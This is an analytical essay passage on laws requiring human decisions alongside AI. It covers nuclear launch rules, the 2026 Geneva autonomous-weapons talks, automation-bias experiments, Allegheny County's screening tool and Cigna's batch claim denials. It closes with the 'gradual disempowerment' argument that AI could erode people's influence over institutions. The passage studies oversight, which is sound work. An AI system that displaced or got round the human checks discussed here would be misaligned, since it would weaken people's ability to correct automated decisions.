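The Senate draft would prohibit the use of AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The Senate ban would be stronger than the policy statement in the 2024 defence act, because it forbids something specific.

But the draft would not fully replace the 2024 framework. On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out. The Arms Control Association's account mentions no rule on early warning either. A president who personally ordered a launch would comply with the draft even if he or she had relied mostly on AI to report the attack, assess it and select the targets, with no officer checking the results.

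Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

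If Bessent's version is right, the understanding covers far more decisions than the Lima statement of 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without having "control" of it. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken the understanding, and an American official writing the new directive has no agreed wording to follow.

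### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Geneva experts on autonomous weapons had been working since 2023 under a mandate to formulate elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Their 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". The phrase had the weaknesses of both, since states disagreed about what control meant and "context-appropriate" left open how much was required.

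Many states could accept flexible wording because their own armed forces already used it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several standards. A British defence publication of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The main disagreement in 2026 was therefore over whether any such standard should become law.

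The Cove also mentions a joint statement at the September 2025 talks in which 42 states said the draft was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. The decision fell to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which began on 16 November 2026. Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* whether it would be another missed opportunity.

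Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiating binding rules. They wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. More than 100 states wanted a new law, arguing that autonomous weapons raise entirely new problems.

The proposal needed the consent of all 128 parties to the convention. Russia objected and held its position through an all-night session that ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, describes both the United States and Russia as reluctant to accept a binding agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they are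 reluctant because they want more freedom to develop the weapons.

In earlier talks, the United States had made a less self-interested argument for caution. It argued that the law of war already applies to every weapon and that a detailed treaty might soon be out of date. But existing law does not specify when a person must look at a target, so states that want to decide this for themselves have reason to prefer existing law, whatever they think of new treaties in general.

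The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, without committing them to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called this a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively.

Nakamitsu is right if the new mandate is compared with the old one, because states had agreed only to formulate elements of an instrument and are now supposed to write the instrument itself. But the result was weak compared with the seven states' proposal. The consensus rule still applies, so Russia or the United States can block the final text in 2028 as easily as Russia blocked negotiations in 2026. Drafters know this and may remove demanding language on human control long before any state has to vote against it.

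No treaty on autonomous weapons yet required human decisions, so the conference had no such requirement to weaken. It left states to follow their own policies for at least two more years. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. According to ABC News, activists say that armed forces have already used drones that strike targets independently in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. If more countries buy such drones before 2028, more of them will have weapons to protect when they negotiate.

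Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties did not need the consent of the major military powers, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

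## What human reviewers add, and whether weaker rules matter

The fixed-case test does not show whether anyone is worse off when a rule becomes weaker. If the bank's clerk would have confirmed every suggested refusal anyway, applicants lose little when the law stops requiring a clerk. But if they would have noticed payslips that contradicted the score, some applicants lose a loan they should have had.

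### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that lawmakers count on reviewers who catch mistakes and mostly get reviewers who don't. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for American risk-assessment tools, and sorted them by what they ask of people:

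| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Organisations can escape the rule with a nominal reviewer |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms when they should not |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The documents do not define it, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

The objection to "meaningful" input matters most, because regulators and the British Parliament have relied on that word to stop rubber-stamping. Meaningful input is usually said to require authority, understanding and information. American judges are already free to disagree with risk scores, and in several places they frequently did so to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output have sometimes made people trust the output more even when it was wrong.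 A score can also change what people pay attention to. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score.

A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends is not necessarily wrong, because judges must consider factors the score leaves out. But Green also cites evidence that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

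Human review is difficult partly because an agency usually buys an algorithm for predicting better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's errors. Green thinks judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one.

Green's other main claim is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame for them. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the detective, because they chose to put it into use.

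### How often people follow wrong advice

Newer experiments show that reviewers differ more than Green's summary suggests. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age from nine countries. Horowitz had overseen the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's weapons directive. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, some of it wrong, that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

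In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as sex and knowledge of AI.

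The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish that, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Training did not seem to help with the opposite mistake, which was sticking to their own answer despite correct advice from the AI. Both groups did this in about 45 per cent of trials, though some of them may simply have felt sure of what they had seen.

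Military crews can kill people by trusting an automated system too much or too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated systems and a habit of relying on the automatic settings contributed to three deaths. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the reverse error in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down. A rule requiring human approval guards against the Patriot kind of failure, but it can't prevent a crew from misreading the situation under stress.

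Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given the same aircraft test to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer after its advice, at an estimated rate of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Changing an answer was often right, so these figures measure reliance on AI, not error. Still, they suggest that a short introductory course could leave a bank's clerks more deferential to AI than no course would.

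Wrong AI advice can badly mislead specialists too. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI rating. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. These radiologists had the authority to disagree, relevant expertise and the image itself, so they would formally have met the conditions of the 2018 guidelines on token involvement.

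The problem may be bad advice more than machines. In another experiment from the same paper, inaccurate advice made people's decisions worse whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Similarly, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports that people in three Dutch experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the 904-person experiment, participants were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. The participants in the last experiment were civil servants, and they did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made them more careful.

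Working conditions also affect how often reviewers correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A bank that lets clerks confirm a refusal with one click, but makes them fill in a form to overturn it, should expect fewer overturned refusals.

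Many of these studies use volunteers who have no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. All four that found no bias used specialists doing tasks from their own field. Laboratory figures may therefore exaggerate how often professionals defer to software at work, although the radiologists' results show that professional experience does not always prevent it.

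### Bankers and recruiters with a biased AI

The experiment closest to the loan case comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. The bankers' applicants were real people who had earlier received a small amount of money and decided how much of it to pay back. The recruiters' applicants had done timed sums. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had repaid more or solved more sums.

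One group decided without AI, a second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they were using and warned those using the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. People deciding alone slightly favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

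The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion. But the participants did not override the AI in the cases where doing so would have prevented discrimination. In follow-up interviews, they said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

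EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded, according to the Commission's summary, that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is sound for reviewers with as little information as those in the study. They saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic AI also used, so they had no independent way to discover when it was wrong about someone. A clerk who can check payslips or telephone the applicant can contribute more.

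### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, in the United States, showed what staff can do when they have information of their own. The county's child-welfare hotline used a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk to the children, and staff decided whether to send an investigator. The tool labelled the highest-risk calls "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of the data behind the scores.

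De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. The investigations supported the staff's judgment, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited in this range but for only 15 per cent of the others.

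Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They were more sceptical of mistaken labels, but still investigated 57 per cent of the calls that had received the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all calls with that label. Some of these investigations may have been justified anyway, because a corrected score is only an estimate and the caller may have reported something the model did not cover.

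De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the staff did well, but they suggest some likely reasons. Staff heard the call and could look up the county's records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. That advantage may not last, since recruits who have always worked with a score have had less practice judging calls without one. A legislature that drops a requirement for human decisions may therefore find it hard to restore a few years later, when fewer people know how to do the work.

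### Denials at Cigna

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, described a much weaker form of review in 2023. Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, software compared the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

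Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a longer reply, it said that the system simply matched codes and used no algorithms or AI. According to Cigna, the system covered about 50 low-cost procedures, 94 per cent of the claims it checked were paid automatically, and medical directors reviewed those whose codes did not match. Cigna also said that nobody was refused care, because patients had already received the treatment, and that their doctors could correct the code and resubmit the claim.

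Most of this reply concerns how much harm the system did, and it is somewhat persuasive on that point, since an unpaid bill for a vitamin test is less serious than a refused operation. But the reply gives no other figure for how long the doctors spent, and it is difficult to see what they could have examined in 1.2 seconds, whether or not the software counts as an algorithm.

The courts have not settled the dispute. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of a class action proceed but dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). A joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) shows the two sides were still exchanging evidence that August.

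The cost of human review can also deter an insurer from denying claims, an effect that experiments on accuracy don't measure. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team designed Cigna's system, told ProPublica that the company had previously paid many small claims because a proper review would have cost more than the bill. Once a denial cost almost nothing, Cigna could refuse claims it used to pay. Before adding one nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

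A requirement for real review had therefore protected patients partly by making refusals expensive, whether or not the doctors were good at spotting mistakes. It presumably also led Cigna to pay for some pointless tests, which policyholders or employers had to fund. An insurer that finds a review too expensive may pay the claim, but a bank may well decide not to offer small loans.

### The case for dropping a rule that produces only signatures

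If a doctor who is required to decide a claim spends only 1.2 seconds on it, abolishing the requirement would seem to do patients no harm. It might even help them, because an insurer could no longer suggest that a doctor had considered the claim. On this view, governments should focus on testing the software and giving people a good way to appeal.

The difficulty of enforcement strengthens this argument. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove that automation bias affected an overseer. Often nobody can say for certain what an unbiased overseer would have decided. A regulator can measure a program's error rate more easily than it can prove that a clerk was biased.

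Testing is better at finding some faults. An auditor who ran the generic AI from the Commission's experiment on enough applicants could have discovered that it favoured men, whereas a banker who saw only 12 pairs could hardly notice a pattern. But a test before launch might not have caught the fault in Allegheny County, which came from the live data. Continuous checks by engineers might have found it, but until someone did, only the call staff could protect the children from its effects.

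Appeals are a weaker replacement than they appear. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a denial of this kind, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unchallenged. One patient appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Green adds that the person who hears an appeal may be no better at judging the algorithm than the original reviewer would have been.

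Green's article is therefore a poor argument for simple repeal, and Green explicitly rejects letting governments rely on algorithms alone. Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. An article in The Parliament Magazine likewise called for tests of human oversight under the EU's AI Act. Its authors had found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after being told how the algorithm worked.

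A bank could test its clerks by mixing applications with deliberately wrong scores into their work and counting how many they caught. If the clerks caught almost none, the bank would have to give them more time or information, or admit that its software was making the decisions.

### Responsibility, refusal and a place to object

The case for requiring human decisions rests on more than accuracy. A person who must sign a decision can be asked to justify it and can refuse to sign. The person affected can also address someone who can change the result.

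Holding someone responsible is useful only if that person had enough control over the decision. The Detroit detective had some control, since nothing forced the police to arrest a man on one match. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a target from outdated data has much less, and holding that officer responsible may protect the people who decided how fast the officer had to work. It is still unknown whether the strike on the school in Minab happened this way. Requiring a human decision can improve accountability if the organisation must also record how much time and information it gave the person.

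Reviewers can refuse to approve a decision, but pressure from their employers can weaken that power. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases at Cigna for nearly 15 years, said she kept finding errors in files prepared by the company's nurses (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, which avoided an almost certain denial. Although people rather than software made these errors, they show that a reviewer who reads the file can catch mistakes. Day said her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job.

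A stronger version of SB 1120, California's law on health insurers, could bar insurers from rewarding fast reviews or require them to publish how long reviews take.

Human reviewers are also witnesses. ProPublica learned how Cigna's system worked partly from former doctors and executives, and it could calculate the average of 1.2 seconds because the company kept monthly figures on each doctor. If software had issued the denials without any doctors, fewer people would have known about the practice and been troubled by it. Good record-keeping rules could make up for some of this lost knowledge, but someone would still have to alert a journalist.

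### Whether institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that governments, companies and other institutions serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. People can withhold their labour or refuse an order, so those in charge have a reason to listen to them. If AI systems do most of this work, that reason weakens, even if nobody intends it and the systems do what their owners want. Formal rights such as voting may remain but count for less. The paper's possible remedies include rules that require human oversight of critical decisions.

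On this view, weakening a rule does harm that does not show up in individual cases. An applicant whom software correctly refuses has lost nothing. But a bank that no longer needs clerks also no longer has to worry that they might object to a lending policy. If thousands of institutions make the same change, ordinary people may have less influence over all of them.

Many human-decision requirements don't make an organization depend on its reviewers enough for this argument to apply. The three Cigna doctors who signed most of the 300,000 denials could in theory have stopped them, but the company could have replaced all three within weeks. A rule that needed 42 clerks to read a day's refusals would give the clerks more bargaining power than a rule that needed one clerk to click. By this argument, reviewers lose most of their bargaining power when the required act shrinks from reading to signing,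 and lose little more when the signature is removed.

A more basic objection is that people do not have to be useful to be protected. Pensioners and children have legal rights even though employers do not need their work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these groups rely on relatives and fellow citizens whom institutions do need, and that there has never been a society in which hardly anyone's work was needed. Neither side can prove its case from past experience.

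AI might also make institutions more accountable. A rejected applicant could use a capable AI assistant to find the error in a score, draft an appeal and compare the bank's treatment of other customers. Few people could afford to hire a lawyer to do this. The assistant would help most where the law still lets the applicant appeal and requires someone to respond.

Law is an unreliable way to preserve people's influence, because governments can drop requirements for human decisions and have repeatedly relaxed them when they became expensive. If institutions stop listening to people they no longer need, they may also abandon rules whose only purpose is to make people necessary.

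The argument is most persuasive for armed force. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd has always needed soldiers willing to do it, and some soldiers have refused. Weapons that select people as targets without an operator would remove that obstacle. A rule that a person must approve each attack would preserve it if the approval took more than a click and the ruler obeyed the rule.
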